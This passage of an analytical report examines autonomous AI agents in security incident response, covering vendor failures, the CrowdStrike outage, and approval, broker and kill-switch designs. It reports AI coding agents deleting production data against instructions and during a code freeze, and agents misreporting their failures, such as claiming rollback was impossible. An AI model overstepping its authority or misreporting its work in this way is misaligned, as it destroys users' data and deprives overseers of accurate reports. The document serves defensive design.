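The only independent test among these accounts was much less favourable. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports that Marcio Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute, built a test network with 18 user accounts and imitated an attacker using many of them. Defender disabled all 18, including the domain administrator's, and nobody could use the network's directory any more.

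This was a small laboratory network, and Johannes Ullrich, the institute's dean of research, stressed that companies need to tune such features. But a more precise detector would not have prevented the result, because Defender correctly detected the signs of an attack. Its response could count as a success if measured by precision. It needed a limit on how many accounts one decision may disable, or at least an exclusion for one emergency administrator. Microsoft declined to comment on the research and advised customers to leave attack disruption on and exclude particular users or machines where necessary.

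Enriquez also described an incident from spring 2025. An employee entered a password on a fraudulent website, and within minutes Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted sign-ins on several machines. This contained the attack, but the company's analysts did not realise that Defender had made these changes. They thought the attacker was spreading through the network and called in the security leadership. Defender's incident page now shows a banner when attack disruption has acted.

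### Automatic repairs on a cloud provider's network

Agents at a large cloud provider have more freedom to plan. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, June 2026) describes LLM agents that repair network equipment such as routers, switches and firewalls, and reports results from production. Malik works on networking for Microsoft's Azure cloud. The incidents are technical faults, such as failed hardware and configuration errors, so the agents do not face an intruder trying to mislead them.

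One agent classifies the incident, a second plans the repair, a third carries it out and a fourth checks the result. Each has only the rights its current task requires and may work only on assigned equipment. Before a repair, the system estimates which customers would suffer if it went wrong, whether other equipment could take over the load, and whether repairs elsewhere would add to the harm. If the possible damage exceeds a set limit, the system blocks the action and calls a person. It also limits how often the agents act and how many devices they affect at once.

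Malik requires every action to be reversible. The agents save a device's configuration before changing it, and the system automatically restores the saved version if the final check fails or the network's health gets worse. But the paper also has a risk category for "destructive" actions and doesn't explain how these could be reversed.

The agents gain authority with experience, in five levels:

| Level | What the agent may do |
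|---|---|
| 0 | Suggest an action for a person to carry out |
| 1 | Act after a person approves |
| 2 | Act alone, with a person reviewing the result afterwards |
| 3 | Act without human involvement on approved types of incident |
| 4 | Also refine its own procedures |

To move up a level, an agent needs a sustained record of fast, successful repairs with few unnecessary actions, rollbacks or human corrections. If failures of one type rise above a limit, the agent automatically loses authority for that type. If failures rise across all types, the whole system can go back to only giving advice. At Level 4, the agent's record is a weaker basis for trust, because an agent that changes its procedures no longer works the way it did when it was promoted.

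In production, the agents resolved more than 90% of well-understood incidents without human help and cut resolution time from hours to minutes. Fewer than 5% of cases involved an unnecessary repair, and Malik reports that none of these had an effect customers could see. The paper does not give the number of incidents, repairs or rollbacks, or the share of all incidents the agents could handle. If they made 10,000 repairs, 5% would be 500 unnecessary changes to a working network. The provider can tolerate many of these because the agents first check that other equipment can take over, but the company has only one invoice server, so it has no other to take over.

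### When a plan fails midway

Neither Microsoft nor Datto documents a way to commit or abandon several response actions together. Their products offer single actions, many of which can be undone, and a failure between two actions leaves the response partly done. Defender can also leave a response partly done without any failure, because Microsoft treats an investigation as complete when each proposed action has been taken, approved or rejected. Suppose Defender quarantines the malicious program on the invoice server but waits for approval to remove a second copy from a system folder. If the administrator rejects that request by mistake, the investigation is complete even though the second copy is still there.

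Malik's system comes closer to handling a whole plan, because an agent checks intermediate results and can respond to a partial failure. The system can restore a device's saved configuration atomically, but Malik does not claim it can do the same for a change that spans several devices. It guarantees only that each message arrives at least once, so agents may receive the same message twice, and each tool must declare whether its action is safe to repeat.

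A company that combines Defender's actions into a longer repair has to write its own playbook for what happens if a step fails. The playbook has to specify which actions should stay in force, such as disabling the attacker's account.

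## Case reports of privileged changes that went wrong

Vendors' manuals describe how to undo a change on a machine that still works and can receive commands, while case reports cover what happens when it can't. None of the cases below required an intruder. Three involve security software that used no language model, five involve LLM agents, and the last is a cluster of outages in November 2026 that nobody has traced to an AI agent. The LLM agents were writing programs or moving files, not responding to attacks, but several had enough access to destroy live data.

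### McAfee's update of April 2010

Antivirus software has the right to block or remove any file, including Windows' own. On 21 April 2010, McAfee released version 5958 of its DAT file, the list of malware descriptions its antivirus product uses. According to Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*, the product mistook svchost.exe for a virus and quarantined it. Windows runs many of its background services inside svchost.exe, so the affected machines shut down or crashed. Marcho (2010), writing for Microsoft that day, warned of machines that restarted repeatedly. Others kept running but lost their network connection, according to *McAfee Update Causing Windows XP SP3 to Shut Down* (2010).

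The fault seemed to affect only Windows XP with Service Pack 3, so tests on other versions of Windows could have missed it. But many companies still used XP, and a test on one such machine would probably have revealed the problem. A simple rule that the product must ask a person before removing any file Windows needs would also have helped.

Quarantine had kept a copy of svchost.exe, so rollback was possible. Prince's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* gives McAfee's instructions. The user had to start the computer in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, install a small file that suppressed the false detection, and then restore svchost.exe. If the user had restored it before suppressing the detection, the antivirus product could have quarantined it again. McAfee's support article, copied in ABC11's *McAfee issues manual fix*, also told users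 not to restart a computer before repairing it.

McAfee corrected the DAT file soon after identifying the problem, but machines that had lost their network connection could not download the correction. SANS Internet Storm Center's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* collected administrators' own repairs. One administrator had every computer copy the suppression file from a server at startup, which worked except in a few cases where files were missing. US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, was still revising its notice, *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), on the evening of 22 April, more than a day after first publishing it.

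### Microsoft Defender's missing shortcuts, January 2023

Defender has similar rights over files. One of its optional rules stops macros, small programs inside Office documents, from calling Windows functions directly. On 13 January 2023, an update to Defender's detection data made this rule match ordinary Windows shortcuts, the files that open programs from the Start menu or taskbar. Defender then deleted them. Woodgate (2023), in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*, explains that this affected only customers who had set the rule to block and installed one of four faulty versions of the data.

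Customers who had set the rule to log without blocking lost nothing. Microsoft's recommended trial period did not protect companies that had finished it and turned on blocking, because the update then changed what the rule detected. Microsoft's incident notice, reproduced by AppRiver, gives false detections as the root cause, which does not explain how the fault got through testing.

The corrected data stopped further deletions but did not bring the shortcuts back. *Latest Defender Update KB2267602 Bug Deletes Shortcuts* reports that the deleted files were not in quarantine and that Defender's restore command did not work. Microsoft published a script that created new shortcuts for many, but not all, common programs. Some administrators had trouble with it and wrote their own, according to ITPro's *Microsoft releases scripts to restore shortcuts deleted in faulty Windows Defender update*.

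Later versions of the script also searched for lost files in any disk snapshots Windows had kept. Microsoft was still improving it on 23 January, ten days after the deletions began. The programs were intact, so the damage was mild compared with McAfee's, but the repair was less reliable because Defender had kept no copies to restore. Saving each shortcut before deleting it would have taken very little space.

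### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, an EDR product, includes a driver in the Windows kernel. The driver starts before ordinary programs so that it can catch malware that also starts early. On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, the company sent out a new version of Channel File 291, which contains patterns for recognising attacks. The file is data, not a program, but the sensor crashed while using it. Because the fault occurred in the kernel, it crashed the whole operating system. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

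CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a missing value. The format for this type of pattern had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch had existed since February but did no harm, because every earlier pattern accepted anything in field 21 and the sensor never tried to read the missing value. One of the patterns released on 19 July required a particular value in that field. When the sensor tried to read a twenty-first value, it went past the end of the list in memory and crashed.

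Several checks had failed to catch this:

- The automated tests also used patterns that accepted anything in field 21.
- The validator, a program that checks each file before release, assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values.
- CrowdStrike had run a stress test on this type of pattern in March but did not test every later pattern in the sensor itself.
- The company did not release pattern files in stages.

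The last omission is surprising because CrowdStrike already released the sensor program in stages. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions went first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike did not apply these precautions to pattern files, which it wanted to deliver quickly.

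#### Why withdrawing the file did not repair the machines

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. This protected machines that were switched off or had not yet downloaded it. A machine that already had the file on disk needed to run long enough to connect to the internet and download the good version. But at each restart the driver loaded and the sensor read the bad file, which could crash Windows before the download finished.

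Sometimes a machine downloaded the corrected file before it could crash again. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart affected machines, connecting them by cable first because a cable gives internet access sooner than Wi-Fi. On 23 July, the company also marked the bad file as malicious in its cloud service, which could automatically fix some machines with good connections.

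Someone had to start each of the other machines in safe mode and delete the file. Microsoft's *KB5042421* gives the steps, and Microsoft also released a USB tool that automated part of the work. If the disk was encrypted with BitLocker, Windows might first require a recovery key. A company that stored its keys on another crashed machine would have had to repair that machine first.

Virtual machines were easier to repair because an administrator could reach their disks from outside. The administrator could attach the disk to a healthy server, delete the file and return the disk, or restore a snapshot from before 04:09 and lose any data saved after it was taken. Microsoft observed that virtual and cloud systems were among the quickest to recover, as were organisations with recent restore points.

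CrowdStrike reported that the number of Windows sensors online was more than 97% of its level in the week before the update on 24 July, and about 99% on 29 July. The number normally varies by about 1%. These percentages include sensors on machines that never crashed, so they overstate the share of crashed machines that customers had repaired by each date.

#### What has changed since

CrowdStrike now releases pattern files in rings, which are successively larger groups of machines. It monitors each ring before moving to the next and rolls the file back if problems appear. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), customers can also set different schedules for test machines and vital servers, or keep a machine on a particular version of the patterns. The sensor can also detect repeated crashes and automatically put the machine into safe mode. This addresses the hardest part of the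 2024 recovery because it works without a connection.

Other security vendors have to follow similar rules. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) requires members of its antivirus partner programme to release updates gradually, in rings, and monitor the results. Microsoft has also built a recovery feature that can download a repair when Windows cannot start. It is on by default in the Home edition, while administrators choose whether to use it on company machines. Microsoft is also developing a way for security products to work outside the kernel, where a crash need not stop the whole machine. CrowdStrike supports this work but still considers kernel access critical for protection.

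Staged release limits the damage from a bad update but doesn't prevent it. If the first ring had held 1% of the 8.5 million machines and CrowdStrike had stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed. Staged release also helps only if the fault appears while the company is monitoring the release. The mismatch between 20 and 21 inputs went unnoticed for almost five months, so it passed through the staged release of the sensor program in February. Staging also delays protection against new attacks, with machines in the last ring waiting longest.

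A response agent can use rings when it patches several hundred similar servers. For Defender updates, Microsoft suggests putting less valuable machines in earlier rings and more valuable ones in later rings. The company with one invoice server can't use rings, so its agent would have to try the update on a copy of the server.

### Gemini CLI and Replit, July 2025

Gemini CLI is an LLM agent from Google that runs commands on a user's computer. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked it to rename a folder and move its contents into a new one. According to AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI*, the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed, and the moves that followed overwrote all but one of the files. When the destination folder doesn't exist, Windows can treat its name as a new name for the file being moved, so each file replaces the one before.

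The agent needed only the rights to change Gupta's own files. It did not check that the folder had been created before moving files into it, although listing the folder would have been enough. Attempts to reverse the moves reportedly failed, and Gupta reported the loss as permanent, so there is no recovery time to report.

The agent's apology, quoted in a comment in Gupta's own post on anuraag2601, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, contained a second mistake. The agent correctly suspected that the first command had failed, but it wrote that the files had gone to "an unknown location", when nearly all of them had been overwritten. A user who believed this would have wasted time searching for them. Someone has to check an LLM's explanation of its own failure against the disk, just like its other output.

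The Replit case of the same month involved both a destructive action and a wrong report about undoing it. Replit runs a service in which an LLM agent writes and operates software for its users. The AI Incident Database records that the agent reportedly ran unauthorised destructive commands during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the software, and that data were lost from production, the live system that customers use.

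The agent's permissions can't have enforced the freeze, since the commands ran. After deleting the database, the agent told the user that rollback was impossible. The user tried it anyway, and it worked. The agent could have made this mistake without intending to deceive, because a model can give a confident answer about a rollback feature without checking it. LatestLY's *Gemini AI Blunder* nevertheless repeats a headline that calls the statement a lie. The length of the outage depended partly on how long the user believed the agent, which is another reason for ordinary software, not the model, to report which actions are still reversible.

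### Agents with broad access in 2026

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, an LLM coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings and payments for car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted on X as lifeof_jer. According to Crane, a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider, removed the database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds.

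An AI coding agent was supposed to be working on staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* reports that the agent used an access token (a digital key) with very broad rights to delete a volume, a unit of disk storage. According to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds*, the agent later admitted it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. It had not checked what else used the volume or read Railway's documentation first.

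The agent's instructions also forbade irreversible commands without the user's approval, but the agent sent the request anyway. Crane concluded that such rules have to be enforced in the token and in the service that receives the request. This is sound advice, since a token limited to staging would have made the agent's wrong assumption harmless. Crane had just lost the company's data and was criticising two suppliers, but the main facts do not depend on the criticism.

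The volume-level backups could not be used because the same request had deleted them. As with the machines that CrowdStrike's update crashed, rollback depended on what had broken. Botcrawl cites Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. More than 30 hours later, Crane still had no clear answer about recovery, and PocketOS was running on an old backup with large gaps. Railway eventually recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* reports that Railway then extended its 48-hour delay before permanent deletion to cover more cases, including requests sent by software, such as the agent's.

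This change gives the customer two days to cancel a deletion, which previously nobody could count on reversing. It is also better than a confirmation request, because an agent might approve the request itself.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, deleted some users' files in July 2026. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who had investigated a handful of reports involving the model GPT-5.6. The deletions happened most often when the user had given Codex full access to the machine, without a sandbox (an isolated area that limits what a program can reach) and without automatic review of its actions. The model tried to make HOME, the name that normally points to the user's personal folder, point to a temporary folder instead. It then deleted the personal folder by mistake.

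This could happen, for example, if the agent changed the value of HOME in one command window and ran the deletion in another, where HOME still had its old value. A safer agent would create a temporary folder under a name of its own. Ordinary software could also check a folder's full path before deletion and refuse to delete it if it is a user's personal folder. Sottiaux explains the cause but doesn't say how many users recovered their files or how long that took.

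Antipov (2026) gives a second-hand account of a third case in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame: how an AI reported its mistake"). Claude Opus 5 confused a developer's production database with the test one. Unlike the agent at Replit, it reported the data loss plainly, so the developer knew at once to look for a backup, but backups restored only part of the data.

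### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit several large organisations in the United States, and some people suspected AI. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported on them for the Associated Press:

| Date | Organisation | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer |
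| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network, which grounded flights for over four hours |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | See below |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft added that neither AI nor agents caused its outage. A cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system became public in the same month, but Grantham-Philips and colleagues treat it as a separate event.

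Only the NSA outage was reportedly linked to urgent patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" after patches for PHP, a programming language used by many websites. AI had helped find the flaws in PHP the month before. The NSA said the network went offline during scheduled routine maintenance. Both statements can be true, because administrators often install patches during planned maintenance, but neither explains which step failed or how long the repair took.

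If Clayton is right, AI contributed to the NSA outage by finding flaws that people then had to patch in a hurry. Nobody reported that an AI agent had installed a bad patch. The outage is still relevant to a response agent because the failure Clayton described came when the systems had to restart, so an agent that checked only whether the patch installed would have recorded a success.

Microsoft's outage shows that a staged release can miss a serious defect. The company began installing the network fix in the summer, but the defect did not cause a global failure until November. An agent that deletes its saved state after a change has worked for a week could not have rolled back the fix.

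### Comparing the causes

The table classifies the cases by what the accounts describe. "Missing scope limit" includes cases in which one decision affected too many machines and cases in which an agent could access data it didn't need. The table omits the November outages because their causes are too poorly documented.

| Case | Wrong diagnosis | Partial execution | False report | Missing scope limit | Undo depended on what broke |
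|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Defender | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| CrowdStrike | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Replit | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| PocketOS | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Codex | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Unclear |

"Wrong diagnosis" covers both mistaking a good file for malware and mistaking a production system for a test system. The CrowdStrike failure involved neither mistake, because the sensor crashed before it could diagnose anything.

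All-or-nothing execution would clearly have helped in only one case, Gemini CLI, where the agent should have abandoned the moves once the first command failed. It prevents damage from changes that stop partway, but in the other cases the harmful action completed as ordered. McAfee's product quarantined the whole file, and CrowdStrike's update arrived intact. At PocketOS, one request deleted both the data and the backups, which is about as close to atomic as an agent's action can get.

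A missing scope limit is the most common fault in these cases and the easiest to fix in advance. A scope limit works even if the agent misdiagnoses the problem or reports it dishonestly. Deployment rings would have reduced the number of crashes in 2024, and a token restricted to staging would have saved the PocketOS database.

Recovery times follow the last column more closely than the size of the original mistake. Replit's user could restore the database because the rollback was still available. CrowdStrike corrected its file in 78 minutes, but its customers needed days to repair machines that couldn't download the correction. These cases are another reason to keep the restore timer on the machine itself and the backups beyond the agent's reach.

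These cases don't show how often such failures happen. Large or strange losses attract attention, such as the one in TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* or the television season in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, though both stories rest on allegations. A half-finished repair on one company's server rarely makes the news, so partial execution may be much more common than the table suggests.

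*Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents did damage without any attacker. Its publisher, Cyera, sells products that protect companies against such damage, but even a perfect collection of failures would not give a failure rate, because it would not include the total number of tasks. 188 failures would be a rate of almost 2% in 10,000 tasks, but about 0.02% in a million. The 8.5 million machines that failed in the CrowdStrike incident don't give a useful rate either, because a single release caused all the failures. A company can measure the rate for its own agent only if it logs every action, including those that cause no trouble.

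## Who may authorise a change, and who can undo it

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had instructions not to run irreversible commands without approval, but nothing enforced them. A company that gives a response agent administrator rights has to decide which changes need a person's approval and make sure the agent cannot make them without it. Researchers disagree about which changes those should be. Some think a person who steps in during a fast attack will probably make matters worse, while others want a person to approve any irreversible change.

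### The argument against live intervention

Kott compares a response agent to a self-driving car. If a pedestrian suddenly appears, the passenger could grab the wheel, but has probably driven little since buying the car and is less alert than the driving system. Kott thinks people are at an even greater disadvantage in cyber defence, because engineers designed cars for human drivers, whereas a network attack produces too much data, too quickly, for a person to follow. Kott had written about the risks of such agents with Ligo and Linkov in 2021. The risk management chapter of the 2023 book argues that human intervention in real time may increase the harm.

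On this view, people should control the agent at other times. Before it goes into service, its designers set its goals, choose its training data, write rules that limit its actions, and test it. Once it is running, a supervisor watches what it does and adjusts its goals or limits without switching it off. On the invoice server, someone might decide during a quiet period that, before two o'clock, the agent may disable the "invoices" account only if files are leaving the machine.

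The argument is strongest when malware has cut the communication link or is faking it, as Kott assumes. A request for approval might then never arrive, or the attacker might forge the reply.

The comparison with driving is less convincing. A driver has perhaps a second to react to a pedestrian, but the theft from the invoice server goes on for half an hour, and the attacks in the AI Security Institute's tests took hours. Rejecting one deletion is also a smaller intervention than taking the wheel, because the agent carries on with everything else. Kott gives no measurements of how often intervention helps or does harm. In the cyber range tests by Nyberg and colleagues, experienced people did better than the trained agent. Even Kott's book has a chapter in which operators approve or modify the agent's actions when conditions permit.

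*Self-Healing by design* (Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen, 2026), a paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, divides cyber-response between a fast loop and a slow loop. The idea comes from the psychology of fast and slow thinking. The fast loop is software on each machine that follows simple rules and reacts immediately. The slow loop is the security operations centre, the team that watches a company's whole network. This team can combine evidence from many machines, but it may face hundreds of decisions during one incident. The system's owner sets the limits that trigger the fast loop, based on how much risk they will accept.

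The fast loop corrects any abnormal behaviour, whether or not an attacker caused it. For example, it can regularly restart a program from a known secure state. This removes malware that exists only in memory, but it would also destroy evidence. For systems that must never stop, Finner and colleagues suggest starting a healthy copy before switching off the faulty one.

### The argument for approval

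A person may know something missing from the agent's data, such as that a strange program is a colleague's urgent repair. A person can also answer for the decision afterwards. If the change is irreversible, human review is the last chance to prevent a mistake. At PocketOS no attack was under way, so waiting an hour for someone to review the request would have done almost no harm.

In *SENTINEL-RL*, Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026) design a response system with human approval built in. They report that security chiefs consistently raise five concerns about autonomous agents: the cost of false alarms, whether someone can reverse an action, how to test it first, whether the records will satisfy an auditor, and when a person must step in. They do not report how many chiefs they spoke to, so the evidence is anecdotal.

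An approval protects the company only if the reviewer examines the request. Vallabhaneni and colleagues estimate that a typical security operations centre handles 10,000 to 100,000 alerts a day, most of them false alarms. If 1% of 10,000 alerts led to a request, and each request took five minutes to check, reviewers would spend more than eight hours a day on them. Under that workload, reviewers may begin to approve requests out of habit.

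The wording of a request can also mislead the reviewer, particularly if an LLM writes it, as one does in SENTINEL-RL. Ordinary software should fill in the facts: the exact command, the machine or account it affects, what will stop working, how to undo it, and what the agent will do if nobody replies. The LLM can then add its reasons.

### When acting at once is better than waiting

A short calculation shows why some actions should wait for approval and others should not. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *H* the harm the action does if the alarm is false, and *L* the extra loss if the attack is real and the agent waits for a reviewer. Acting at once costs (1 − *p*)*H* on average, and waiting costs *pL*. Acting at once is therefore better when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which is the same as

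*p* > *H*/(*H* + *L*)

Suppose the theft costs the company $5,000 a minute and a reviewer takes 40 minutes to reply, so *L* is $200,000. A reversible action that would do $2,000 of harm passes the test if the attack is at least about 1% likely to be real (2,000/202,000). An irreversible action that would do $500,000 of harm passes only if that likelihood is at least about 71% (500,000/700,000). If the reviewer replied in 20 minutes, *L* would halve and the threshold for the irreversible action would rise to about 83%. A company with someone awake and on duty can therefore reserve more decisions for people.

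The first action also changes the calculation for the rest. Once the agent has blocked the attacker's address, files stop leaving, and a further delay might cost only $5,000. These are the thresholds with invented but plausible amounts:

| Action | Harm if the alarm is false | Threshold while files are leaving | Threshold after the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the attacker's address | $2,000 | 1% | Already done |
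| Disable the "invoices" account | $20,000 | 9% | 80% |
| Erase the server and reinstall it | $500,000 | 71% | 99% |

The agent should begin with the least harmful action that stops the loss, then ask a person about the others. If the attacker signs in again from a second address, *L* rises and the agent has to repeat the calculation.

The rule depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's estimate of *p* is accurate.
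- Acting at once prevents the whole of *L*.
- If the attack is real, the reviewer would approve the same action, so its side effects are the same either way.
- The reviewer is always right, and the reviewer's time costs nothing.
- The company can afford the worst case. If losing $500,000 would bankrupt it, an average is a poor guide.

Reviewers make mistakes. If they approve half of all false alarms out of habit, waiting prevents only half of *H*, and the threshold for the irreversible action falls from 71% to 56% (250,000/450,000). If they approved everything, the review would only add delay. By the formula, it would then be better to act at once, but a mistaken erasure would still cost $500,000, whoever permitted it. The company would do better to improve the review or forbid the action.

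At a threshold as low as 1%, the agent would act on 99 false alarms for every real attack, which would cost $198,000 to save $200,000. The company should therefore limit how often the agent may take even a cheap action.

People have to estimate *H* and *L* before an attack, because nobody will stop at 1:30 in the morning to work out what a missed invoice run would cost. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends preparing a decision tree for containment that sets out what the company can isolate without breaking its live systems and what doing nothing would cost.

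### Separate rights to observe, change and undo

A threshold is useless if the agent can ignore it. The company can enforce its decisions by splitting the rights to observe, make changes and undo them between different parts of the system.

The observing part can read logs and settings but cannot change them. It is the part most exposed to text from outsiders, so an instruction planted in that text reaches software that cannot carry it out. The observing part can still pass on a false conclusion, so the part that makes changes must not treat its output as a command.

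Changes are harder to separate on Windows. A program with administrator rights can usually give itself any right it lacks, so giving each part its own administrator account would achieve little. It is safer to let a small conventional program, a broker, hold the administrator rights and accept requests from the agent, so that the LLM never receives the administrator's password. Like the software of Koutidis and colleagues, the broker allows only a short list of actions. For each request, it checks the target, the limits and any approval, saves the old state, and then makes the change.

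A third account should hold the right to undo changes, and the on-call administrator should be able to use it even if the agent has crashed. This account should only be able to write back saved values. Making a change and undoing it may need different rules. For example, the agent might be allowed to block an address without approval, but a person should approve any undo that restores access.

#### Rights that shrink and expire

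The broker should also grant rights for one task at a time. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes how to do this when one agent passes work to another. Each agent receives only part of what the previous one holds, and every right has an expiry time. The last agent's authority is the overlap of all the sets in the chain, leaving out any rights that have expired. On the invoice server, the chain might look like this:

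| Holder | May change | Until |
|---|---|---|
| On-call administrator | Accounts, programs and firewall rules on every server | 8:00 |
| Planning agent | Accounts, programs and firewall rules on the invoice server | 4:00 |
| Executing agent | The "invoices" account on the invoice server | 2:00 |

If a planted log entry leads the executing agent to try to disable the administrator's account, the request fails, however convincing the entry is, because that account lies outside the overlap. The agent could still disable "invoices" for a bad reason, because it has the right to disable that account.

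A plan can be left half finished if its authorisation expires partway through. Before the first step, the broker should check that enough time remains to complete the plan. The right to undo changes should also last longer than the right to make them.

Besides allowing or refusing a request, Tallam's design can pause the agent, refer the decision to a person, narrow the agent's rights, modify the command, defer it until a condition holds, or roll back an effect. Its decisions also depend on what the agent did earlier. For example, an agent that has read confidential data may lose the right to send anything outside the company, even though each action is permitted on its own.

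An action goes ahead only if every relevant control confirms it. This is the right default for a deletion. But during an attack, the service that checks identities may be down, and then the agent couldn't block the attacker. The company could let the broker approve a few emergency actions locally, such as blocking one outside address.

In tests of the decision-making component, the software calculated the reduced rights correctly in every trial. Each decision took less than ten microseconds, so speed is no reason to omit such checks. Tallam supports the design's guarantees with informal arguments, not formal proofs, and has not yet tested the whole system with working agents.

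### Scope limits, trial runs and levels of autonomy

The broker can also enforce the scope limit that Defender lacked on Enriquez's test network. It might let the agent disable up to three accounts per decision and six per hour, but never the emergency administrator's account. Without the hourly limit, the agent could get around the per-decision limit by splitting one large action into several small ones. An attacker may try to use up the allowance by making unimportant accounts look compromised, so when the agent reaches a limit, the broker should call a person as well as refuse further changes.

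Designers assign autonomy in two ways. In Malik's system for a cloud provider, an agent earns a higher level through a record of successful repairs. Vallabhaneni and colleagues instead assign a level to each action, according to how much harm it could do. A company needs both methods, because a new agent may be bad at choosing even reversible actions, and an agent that has restarted many services correctly should not gain permission to erase servers as a result.

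A trial can begin in shadow mode, in which the agent only proposes actions and people compare them with what they did themselves. The agent can then act on test machines, then on one or two unimportant servers, and then on larger groups of servers. Each new version of the model should go through the trial again.

The number of trials limits what the company can conclude. If an agent makes 100 proposals without a serious mistake, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 such proposals, the upper limit is about 1%. These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real attacks, but attackers have every reason to make their attacks different. If one mistake could erase a server, a few hundred proposals without a serious mistake are weak grounds for removing human approval.

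### A stop control that the agent cannot alter

On 3 November 2026, CrowdStrike launched a kill switch for AI agents that run inside a company. According to *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents* (Subin, 2026), the product detects what agents are doing, but a person must decide to cut one off or reinstate it. The switch leaves the agent's code in place but stops the agent from restarting and cuts its access to the company's network and to the AI model that guides it. CrowdStrike (2026) describes quick control over model access as a foundation for coordinated containment across its products.

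Cutting off the model prevents new decisions, but it does not cancel orders the agent has already sent. In the 2:15 report from the invoice server, the order to the company firewall might still take effect later. An installer the agent has started will also keep running unless the switch kills it, and killing it halfway may leave the installation incomplete.

A response agent needs both an orderly stop and an emergency stop. During an orderly stop, the broker refuses new requests, finishes or reverses the current step, cancels waiting orders where it can, and reports the rest as uncertain. Timers that restore earlier settings should keep running, because an administrator may be depending on one to reopen a connection. The emergency stop ends everything immediately and is meant for cases where the agent is doing harm and leaving changes half-finished is the lesser problem.

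Critics cited by Subin think an emergency stop is too complicated to build across many systems, data centres and AI models. A broker makes a stop easier to build on a company's own machines because every change has to pass through it. The agent must not have permission to change the broker, the stop control, the logs or the undo records. An attacker has a motive to trigger the stop, since it switches off the defending agent. Stopping the agent should therefore alert the on-call administrator and leave existing blocks in place.

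### SENTINEL-RL as an example

SENTINEL-RL, a system by Vallabhaneni and colleagues, looks for attackers who use stolen passwords to move from one machine to another. It maps which machines sign in to which others. More than 25 sign-ins from one machine within ten seconds trigger an alert. A neural network then summarises the surrounding part of the map as 64 numbers, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning selects where to look for evidence.

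The policy can query the company's EDR product, its account directory, threat reports or its firewall. It can give a verdict only after collecting evidence from at least two sources. One LLM explains the recommendation to the analyst, and another, the critic, checks whether the evidence supports it. This division of work keeps the LLMs from choosing the response.

Three tiers determine who authorises an action:

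| Tier | Example | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reading | Search the logs | None; the system records it |
| 2. Reversible containment | Quarantine an inbox | The critic |
| 3. High-stakes or irreversible change | Disconnect a machine or part of the network | A person |

Vallabhaneni and colleagues describe the second tier as automatic, but elsewhere they contradict this by requiring a person to approve any change to the infrastructure. Under that requirement, SENTINEL-RL could not contain anything on its own.

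They also place disconnecting a machine in the third tier, even though Defender lets an administrator release an isolated machine. Their caution would make sense for the invoice server just before two o'clock.

#### The reversal script and the copy of the network

The agent must prepare a script to reverse each action it proposes. The script goes into the incident ticket, where an analyst can run it with one click. This requirement is sensible for changes to accounts or firewall rules, but no script can recover erased data without a backup. Scripts written by an agent may also be wrong, as many were in the *EvoUndo* experiment.

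SENTINEL-RL also tests the proposed containment on a simplified copy of the network. The test should show, for example, if an action would cut off the only working DNS server, which other machines need to find addresses. On the invoice server, it would reveal the missed invoices only if the copy included the two o'clock job and its dependence on the account. The same copy could be used to test the reversal script by making the change, undoing it and comparing the result with the starting state.

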